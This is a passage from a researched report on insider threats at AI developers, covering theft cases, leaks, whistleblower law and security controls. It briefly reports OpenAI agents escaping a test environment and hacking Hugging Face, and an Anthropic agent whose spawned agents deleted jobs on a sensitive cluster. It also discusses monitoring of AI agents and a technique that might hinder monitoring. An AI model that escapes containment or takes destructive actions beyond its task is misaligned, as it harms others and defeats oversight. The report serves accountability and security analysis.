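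Accountability went furthest in this case, but Ding's punishment also depended on the timing of an unexpected tip. If the outsider who alerted Google had waited two weeks, Ding would probably have been in Beijing. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so prosecutors would have had to wait for him to travel to a country that would hand him over.

These findings suggest that a company that wants to deter theft would do better to spend on detection than to lobby for longer sentences. xAI says it found the alleged copying by its engineer Xuechen Li within 17 days, through a routine review. If other engineers believe their employer would do the same, that belief may deter them more than any sentence Chhabria could have imposed in September. Early discovery may shorten the eventual sentence by limiting the loss, but Nagin's evidence suggests that the overall deterrent would still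 be stronger.

### Penalties outside the courtroom

Getting caught has consequences besides prison. Ding was a criminal defendant for almost 30 months before his sentencing and went through an 11-day trial. Future employers who search for his name will learn what he did. The damage to his career may matter more to him than a year in prison, and he would have suffered it even if Chhabria had granted the home confinement his lawyers requested.

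Other cases suggest that these penalties are more common than prison. In five of the eight cases in the report's opening table, someone accused of wrongdoing has at least lost a job or a job offer, or been arrested. The exceptions are the two leaks of model weights, whose sources remain unnamed, and xAI's suit against OpenAI, in which no former employee was a defendant. Li lost his offer from OpenAI, though no criminal charges against him are known. This pattern gives more support than Ding's sentence to the view that trust largely holds, since such losses can begin as soon as an employer discovers a theft, long before a judge decides on a punishment.

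But these losses vary with the offender's prospects. Arbitrators ordered Levandowski to pay Google $179 million in a dispute over his recruitment of its staff, and he filed for bankruptcy in 2020. After the pardon, he went back to running a company that makes self-driving systems for trucks. Investors may forgive a conviction if the offender has rare skills, particularly in a field short of experts. An engineer who has already arranged a new life abroad has less to fear from an American employer's opinion, and Ding had resigned before Google discovered what he had taken.

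Penalties of this kind also fall on people before anyone has proved the accusations against them. An engineer wrongly suspected of theft can lose a job, spend heavily on lawyers and remain hard to employ after an acquittal. That is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because penalties give people a reason to stay honest only to the extent that honest people can expect to avoid them.

The Google case therefore gives the fifth premise only partial support. Ding was punished, and the punishment as a whole was probably heavy enough to make most engineers regret the theft. But punishment was unreliable, since Ding had been uploading files for almost a year before Google questioned him about any of them. An engineer deciding today whether to copy a file has more reason to think about that delay than about Ding's sentence.

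## Whether leaks to the press and the public count as broken trust

A court has sentenced only one of the insiders in these cases, but Meta fired about 20 employees for leaking after a single investigation in early 2025. They allegedly told outsiders things Meta wanted to keep private, and OpenAI has dismissed several people on similar grounds. Nobody is known to have accused the Meta employees of selling files or taking them to a rival.

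A thief usually wants to share a secret only with whoever will pay for it, while someone who leaks to inform others wants more people to know. The employer may lose the same information either way, so motive alone does not determine how much harm a disclosure does.

### Aschenbrenner and the memo to the board

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. According to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024), the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, to send the board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 but denied that the memo was the reason. The technology news site The Information reported that he had allegedly leaked information to journalists.

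Aschenbrenner gave a different account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company had formally warned him for sending the security memo to the board, and later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

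These details come only from Aschenbrenner, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*. The two sides disagree about who received the information and why he lost his job. If he is right, the disclosure did little damage, because a forecast date might interest investors but would not help a rival build anything. OpenAI has not publicly shown any harm from it.

### Meta's 20 dismissals

Fortune (2025) reported that a Meta executive threatened in a January 2025 memo to fire employees who leaked, and that someone soon leaked the memo. A month later Meta announced that it had fired employees for leaking and expected to fire more. It told Quartz that its rules forbade leaks "no matter the intent", but did not say what these employees had disclosed or to whom.

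*Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025) reported that internal memos and recordings of company meetings had recently reached the press. eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot* linked the firings to pressure on the company over its chief executive's political shift. The leaks may have had little to do with AI, and the known ones embarrassed Meta more than they helped its competitors.

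Meta had about 74,000 employees, so it dismissed roughly one in 3,700 for leaking. The true share of leakers was probably higher, since the investigation may not have identified all of them.

### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two outside groups examine its records for six days: METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

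OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information and "breaking the trust essential to our work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The company told reporters about a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It has not said publicly what the three disclosed.

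Reports differ on what they allegedly shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The contact was reportedly Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, one of the two organisations OpenAI had invited in. That invitation would not have covered every subject, but it makes an unauthorised conversation harder to tell from an authorised one.

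The three answered in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that were still being developed during the investigation, and that Balesni had been seeking an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang's case involved an executive's email. She said she had access because she had once needed it for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

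The researchers also denied being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. The article raised concerns about a new technique that might make the model harder to monitor. The researchers wrote that the article had set back their own work on limiting such techniques.

Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety above its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with the evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

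The researchers' account is specific, but they chose what to include. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, but outsiders can't check its claim without them. All three researchers had criticised the pace of AI development or warned about its risks on social media weeks earlier and kept their jobs. This somewhat supports OpenAI's denial, although a company could tolerate criticism for a few weeks and then look for a reason to end it.

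Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified their dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). No lawsuit or criminal charge against Aschenbrenner or the three researchers is known.

### How companies look for leakers

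OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. Stephanie Palazzolo first reported this in The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give the system a news article, and it searches internal documents, emails and Slack messages for the same information. It then lists the files or channels where the information appeared and the people who could open them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

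After one article based on a leak, a company may have hundreds of suspects. Suppose it has 3,000 employees, and 300 of them could open the file behind the first article and 200 could open the file behind the second. If access to one file was unrelated to access to the other, about 20 people could have opened both. A third article might reduce the list to one or two. But this assumes that the same person leaked every time and took the information from a file. If the leaker heard it over lunch, the search would point to the wrong people.

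Another method is to give each employee a slightly different copy. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending emails that looked identical but had different patterns of one or two spaces between sentences. Ten such gaps allow 1,024 patterns, enough to give everyone at a medium-sized company their own. The method fails if a reporter paraphrases the email or the leaker retypes it.

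OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. They could have done this to destroy evidence, but many people who work on security use the setting routinely. Once the messages are gone, an investigator can prove that a conversation took place but has little idea of what anyone said.

All these methods can identify people who were right to speak as well as people who were not. A system that searches staff messages for the source of a news story could just as easily search for the person who alerted a regulator.

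### Disloyalty or accountability

Meta has a practical reason for refusing to consider intent. An employee who wants to expose a danger may not know what else a document reveals, such as a training method that a rival could use. The three researchers' complaint about the Astra article suggests that even people who share a leaker's worries may think the leak made things worse.

Leaks also count against the third premise of the trusted-insider argument, that people keep the promises they made in exchange for access. Someone who leaks for a good cause has still decided that the promise does not apply this time. If thousands of employees each reserve the right to make that decision, their employer can't predict which information will stay secret.

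The opposing argument is that employees may have nowhere else to take their concerns. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar sequence at technology companies, in which executives lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, and some of its members go to reporters.

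One of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Publicity changed what the company did without anyone having to reveal how to build a model.

Events before the Hugging Face hack suggest that internal warnings can fail even when staff use the proper route. Months beforehand, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to The New York Times. The House Democrats cited this report in their letter and added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Congress.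 Without the press report, lawmakers might not have known to ask about the warnings.

This defence applies only to some leaks. A recording of an executive discussing politics may interest the public, but it does not reveal a danger that managers have ignored. Even a justified leak can contain more than it needs to. A disclosure is easier to defend as accountability when the employee first tried to raise the problem internally, left out technical details, and chose a recipient who could act on it. By his own account, Aschenbrenner met the first condition when he went to the board.

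### What the law protects

A person who gives a reporter a memo to expose a danger rarely intends to benefit anyone economically, so the ordinary criminal offence of trade-secret theft would seldom apply. The company may still be able to sue, because civil liability does not require the person to profit from the disclosure. If the information is not valuable enough to be a trade secret, the company can still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

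The whistleblower provision in the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person only from liability for revealing a trade secret, and does not stop the employer from firing them. It also applies only if the person suspects a violation of law, and many dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was meant to fill part of this gap. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who has the power to investigate. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over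 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers such a risk may have to rely on older state law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The two people who warned about monitoring at OpenAI spoke to the right recipients, but they might have struggled to show a danger on the scale that SB 53 requires. They would have had a better case if poor monitoring had violated the safety framework that the act requires large developers to publish and follow.

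| Who receives the information | Immunity from a trade-secret suit | Protection from dismissal under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Government official | Yes, for a confidential report of a suspected violation of law | Yes, for the state attorney general or a federal authority, if the report meets the act's conditions |
| Manager or internal investigator | Rarely needed | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Outside safety group | No | No |
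| Journalist | No | No |

The law therefore probably did not protect the OpenAI researchers' contacts with outside groups. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that he knew of no law protecting that kind of disclosure and thought there probably should not be one. He added that this did not make the firings right, and that he would wait for more facts.

No federal whistleblower law written for AI workers is known to be in force. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it has presumably covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public in November. Federal labour law lets most employees who are not managers discuss pay and working conditions with one another, and in many circumstances with reporters. Neither law would generally protect someone who told a newspaper that a lawful model was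 dangerous.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law. It covers reports to the government and within the company, so a leak to a journalist would remain unprotected even if it passed. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Republican senators had blocked attempts to speed up two other AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

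### Whether a leaker would also steal or misuse a model

If every leaker counted as an offender, Meta's 20 dismissals alone would more than double the number of people accused in the eight main cases, without adding any known loss of model weights or chip designs. Most of the people counted would be staff who had talked about internal politics, but a critic could still use the total to argue that AI companies are full of disloyal employees.

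A leak to a journalist is weak evidence that the leaker would sell secrets. Leakers usually earn nothing and risk a well-paid job, while thieves take a similar risk for money or a better position. Ding copied designs while looking for work in China, whereas Aschenbrenner, by his own account, wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more carefully.

A leak to the press or the public is somewhat better evidence about whether the leaker would misuse a model. Someone who breaks a confidentiality rule because they think the rule is wrong might also break a rule about how to use an unreleased model, if they believed the cause was good. They might even release the weights, as the LLaMA leaker did for no known payment. But a person who risks their career to warn about a dangerous model also seems less likely than most to use it recklessly. The reason for a leak is therefore a better guide to the risk of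 misuse than the leak itself.

Leaks are more informative about a company's defences. When a memo threatening to fire leakers reaches reporters almost at once, monitoring has failed to stop a short document from getting out, and the threat has failed to deter at least one employee. A thief could send out a short training method in the same way. Model weights are far larger, so a company that cannot keep a memo private might still notice someone copying them.

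### What strict secrecy costs

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned those still at OpenAI on social media that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Nobody has measured how many employees now keep quiet, and people who have just lost their jobs may overestimate the effect. Still, staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

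Dangers, like secrets, are harder to hide when more people know about them. Suppose five employees notice a serious flaw and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 41%. The real fall could be larger, because a well-publicised dismissal frightens all five at once.

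A company can reduce this harm without giving up its secrets. It can let staff take a concern to the board or an approved evaluator without asking their manager, and keep those reports from the people who investigate leaks. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect employees who follow them and make it easier for OpenAI to prove that someone broke them.

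## Whether companies still depend on trust: what they changed after the cases

Written rules work on people who mean to follow them. A company also needs checks that work when an employee is disloyal, such as a system that requires a second person's approval before releasing a file. With enough of these checks, it would matter less whether vetting had let the wrong person in or whether that person kept a promise, so the trusted-insider argument could almost do without its second and third premises.

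AI companies have added many checks on insiders since 2024, often for reasons that had little to do with their own staff. They have concentrated on model weights and done less to protect ideas. Anthropic, which has published detailed commitments, does not claim to be protected against the employees who have the most access.

### RAND's five levels

The usual yardstick for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing an employee, extorting one, and getting an accomplice hired. It also describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below.

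| Level | Attackers it should stop | How it treats insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training and limits on access |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Leaves them out |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A programme to detect insider threats; several people approve sensitive steps |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A more advanced programme, with occasional tests of employees' integrity |
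| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody gets physical access without supervision |

RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. A company could take every measure listed for that level and still have little protection from an engineer who decides to take the weights. At level 3, it has to reduce the number of people with access and have those who remain use the model in a way that makes it difficult to copy. It also has to search its premises routinely for unauthorised devices, such as the recorder OpenAI found when it checked a conference room.

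Requiring a second person's approval helps a lot when few people have access. Suppose each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to steal, and a theft now takes two willing people.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The rule does much less for a group of 1,000. Even the smaller figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the second person really examines the request and dishonest people don't work together. Relatives and friends may act together, as prosecutors say the three engineers in the Iran case did.

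RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical. The arithmetic favours the first group, but it doesn't include the work that would be lost. RAND thought companies could avoid much of that loss with software that lets people work with a model without handling its weights.

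RAND offered the levels as guidance, not as a compliance standard. It judged level 5 out of reach in 2024 and expected companies to need help from the national security community to achieve it.

### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

In July 2026, RAND extended the scale with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which sets out five matching levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model. A new technique may fit into a few lines of code, far less than the terabytes a leading model's weights fill.

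These techniques are worth stealing. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance. The experts in the study thought that even the least capable attackers could feasibly get such secrets through people. Some employees reveal them unintentionally, in a conference talk or over a drink.

The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need, so that few people know the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal classification of information and insider-threat programmes at level 3, and they think leading companies could probably start on these now. Levels 4 and 5 would change daily life at a laboratory, with isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

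This update fits the known cases better than the original scale does. Employees of developers have so far been accused of taking designs, code, documents and conversations, but none is known to have taken model weights. A company could therefore guard its weights very well and still lose all of these other materials.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework of safety commitments, in September 2023. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard applies to some insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, quotes a passage in which Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the people it meant to stop and promised robust controls against "basic insider risk".

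At first, the only insiders that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as one who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Many of these people may be ordinary engineers. Excluding them means the company's claim doesn't cover the employees who could most easily take a model.

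Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. Its main worry about weapons was that many people might get a model without safeguards, and it thought a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone was more likely to cause this than theft. It also wrote that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

The second reason is the first premise of the trusted-insider argument, here justifying a narrower promise. It is a fair point about how likely a theft is, but it understates the harm one could do, because a single person who posts the weights online makes them available to everybody, as the LLaMA leak showed. Anthropic also first released a model under this standard in the same month, so it may have adjusted the standard to what it could already meet.

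Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage, which, according to the critique, includes espionage by teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic relies on data centres run by those companies, and some of their staff can presumably get close to the machines that hold its models. Like Mistral with its customer, Anthropic has to trust people whom another company hired.

The exclusion was still in place in August 2026, when Anthropic published a risk report covering the previous six months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post about the document on ai.rud.is, notes that the report again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that use previously unknown methods of attack. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer is currently secure against these attackers.

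### What Anthropic has built

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of controls it had or planned. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The company would also compartmentalize sensitive information, sweep its offices for listening devices, and encourage staff to report insider risks. By August 2026 it listed ten controls on weights in the risk report, including approval by two people and limits on how much data can leave its systems. It blacked out the caveats to six of the ten without showing which six, so outsiders can't tell how fully any one of them applies.

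Anthropic then went further than that list. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It said it made these changes because its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its own AI agents were multiplying. Many of these measures would also restrict a disloyal employee.

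Anthropic's plans for monitoring are more ambitious. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets the goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would log all critical work on its models and have AI search the logs for trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". This is a public goal against which Anthropic will grade itself, not a hard commitment.

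Anthropic's monitoring of its employees' AI use has gaps. The company described an employee whose AI use it did not log, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs running there. Anthropic believes this was an accident but has no record to confirm it. ai.rud.is reports that the monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters. Anthropic discovered the incident because the jobs were gone, so it could miss a theft that disrupts nothing.

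The policy also recommends a standard that would close the gap left in 2025. Anthropic thinks that once AI can replace a company's whole research staff or dramatically speeds up progress, the developer should show that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could do little to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following such advice alone, so its current commitments are weaker than the standard it recommends.

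### The contractors nobody at Anthropic had vetted

Anthropic's worst disclosures concerned contractors rather than employees. AI developers pay large numbers of contractors to chat with a model and judge its answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 of them used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of what they would have caught.

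Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled kind of would-be attacker, and that such a person could probably have been hired. If each of the 50,000 had a one in 100,000 chance of wanting to misuse the model in this way, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one did.

Nothing suggests that anyone succeeded. Anthropic had a model search the conversations afterwards. Its staff then read the 62 flagged ones that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

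In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had used its models beyond their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, which the contractors had been able to access for about two weeks. This seems to be the vendor incident that Anthropic said it was investigating that month. The contractors did not obtain any model weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it. As in the Google case, the company learned of the problem from someone outside.

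### OpenAI before and after the recorder

OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024, well before someone hid a recorder behind a television. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter controls on sensitive information and "enhanced vetting of staff", as reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The work had sped up in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that OpenAI said had improperly copied its own.

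SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) gives more of the newspaper's findings. OpenAI used a system it called "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. It had applied this to o1, a model it developed in 2024. It also put fingerprint scanners on sensitive rooms and cut some systems off from outside networks. Much of what OpenAI did about insiders came from alarm over DeepSeek's alleged copying, which did not involve a disloyal employee.

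OpenAI has also been hiring people to detect insider threats. Its job advertisement *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* offers between $266,000 and $385,000 a year plus shares. The engineer would write and tune rules for spotting misuse of access and theft of intellectual property, and supply evidence for investigations by the legal and personnel departments. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a company can detect, but OpenAI evidently considers the problem serious enough to pay that salary.

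Reuters published a much less flattering account in November 2026. Five people told the agency that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to think that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The main complaint, in the version AsiaOne carried, was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone who could read the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

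For years the store's size and untidiness may have partly protected it, but AI agents can now read through that much material. OpenAI's internal AI tools may also have made other documents easier to find. According to a court filing, the engineer charged over the recorder used one of these tools to look for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

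OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store contains neither its model weights nor critical details of its models. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research, and one of the five sources agreed that it had.

The two accounts can both be right. OpenAI could have restricted access to a few projects such as o1 while leaving most of its code open to most of its engineers. The question then is how much valuable information was outside the restricted projects. OpenAI's answer is reassuring about weights but less so about methods, since a few lines of ordinary-looking code may be enough to reveal one.

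In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. This was a month before staff found the recorder, so the discovery can't have prompted it. The move suggests that OpenAI didn't think its existing controls were good enough.

### Google, Meta and xAI

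Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in its February 2025 safety framework. Google recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. RAND's definition of level 2 doesn't include protection against insiders. Google has since revised the framework, and it may now protect its models better than it recommended then. Ding's trial provides little evidence about Google's current protections, because the witnesses described the safeguards it had in 2022 and 2023.

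In the same month, Meta published a framework under which it would restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts, and protect those models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Keeping its Superintelligence Lab in a separate building follows the same approach. This approach reduces the number of people Meta has to trust, but Meta still relies on the honesty of those with access.

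xAI's draft framework, also from February 2025, aimed to stop determined thieves who were not working for a government from stealing its model Grok. An engineer leaving for a rival would fit that description. By its own account, xAI discovered Xuechen Li's copying quickly that summer but had not blocked it.

These are mostly statements of intent, and they give little evidence of how well the measures work. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failures. Anthropic's lapses are prominent partly because it disclosed them, so other companies have not necessarily had fewer.

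### What an auditor would check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves or from people who have worked for them. Anthropic has promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. It must get an outside review of a risk report's substance only if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits a good deal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for such a review at any time but had not done so by August.

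One outside test went deeper. Early in 2026, a member of METR, the non-profit that later examined OpenAI's records, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The tester found several that Anthropic had not known about, and the company has fixed some of them.

Audits may soon become more common. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until the standards appear, it is unclear whether auditors will have to look at insiders, because "internal controls" could mean rules about who may open a model's weights or committees and paperwork.

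Google would have done well in an audit of its paperwork, but Ding still took its files for almost a year. A more useful audit would compare the list of people who can reach the weights with what their jobs require, and check whether the company reviews what departing staff have copied. RAND's third level also calls for tests in which an outside team acts as a disloyal employee. A team that goes unnoticed reveals a gap in detection that a review of policy documents would miss.

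### What the checks cost

The best evidence of how much these changes disrupted other work comes from Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026 and paused most new features. Some researchers left model training to help. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer, so the worst of the disruption lasted a few months. A company that was losing to its rivals might not have taken that risk.

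Compartments continue to hinder work after the engineers go back. People at OpenAI told the Financial Times that tenting slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one said, though they thought the company had become better at giving people only what they needed. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring project may repeat an experiment that has already failed there. It is also harder for safety staff to raise concerns about a model when they aren't allowed to know how it works.

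Anthropic made a smaller trade of this kind in July. It had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The change leaves fewer people who could give away a secret, but also fewer who could notice when a public report leaves out something important.

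The downsides of surveillance are harder to measure. Like the hunt for leakers at OpenAI, it can expose whistleblowers as well as thieves. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to retaliate, but employees may find those assurances harder to believe once AI is reading the records of their work.

Tighter security also benefits the honest staff it inconveniences. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval to copy a model is less worth bribing or threatening, and a good record of who opened what can quickly clear an innocent person. Employees can easily overlook these benefits because they notice the extra approval step every day but may never learn that it deterred a foreign intelligence service from approaching them.

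Tighter security could hurt recruitment most at the higher levels. No figures show that it has driven researchers away so far, and the measures at level 3 are familiar from other industries. Vetting to government standards could rule out many candidates, because the United States generally gives security clearances only to citizens, and OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan estimates that half of the world's top AI researchers are not American. Those who could pass might still prefer a company that lets them travel and publish freely, and in California they could join one the day after they quit.

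## What known cases can say about unknown ones, and about internal use of models

Whether tighter security is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how many insiders would abuse their access without it. The public cases are the main evidence, but they include only abuses that somebody discovered and disclosed. Most of these cases also involve stolen files, while the trusted-insider argument is about people who use models at work.

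### How companies found out

In two Chinese cases, insiders did damage without taking anything. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in 2024 for interfering with colleagues' training runs. He admits stopping another intern's programs but disputes most of the rest, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). In the other case, a Beijing engineer surnamed Wang deleted another department's AI models, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

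The table compares the detection lags in these and the earlier cases.

| Insider | Detection lag | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | About 19 months | Tip from outside the company |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | 17 days | Routine review of transfer logs |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Two days for the recorder; longer if he made earlier recordings | Staff check of a conference room |
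| Former OpenAI hardware employee (alleged) | Between five weeks and a little over four months | Investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit |
| Contractors using Anthropic's models | About two weeks, for Mythos Preview | Tip from outside the company |
| Tian, ByteDance (disputed) | About ten days by his account; four to five months by former colleagues' | Chance look at the code on one machine |
| Wang, Beijing | More than 17 hours | Operations staff noticed a fault |

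The companies' own checks led to three of the seven discoveries, and the other four depended on an outsider, a lawsuit or luck. Google's systems also flagged Samaneh Ghandali, one of the engineers in the Iran case, but prosecutors have not said how long she had been sending files by then.

If companies noticed nearly every abuse themselves, few cases would come to light through outsiders or luck. Four of the seven did, which is worrying, although the sample is tiny and reporters may take more interest in a case that embarrasses the company.

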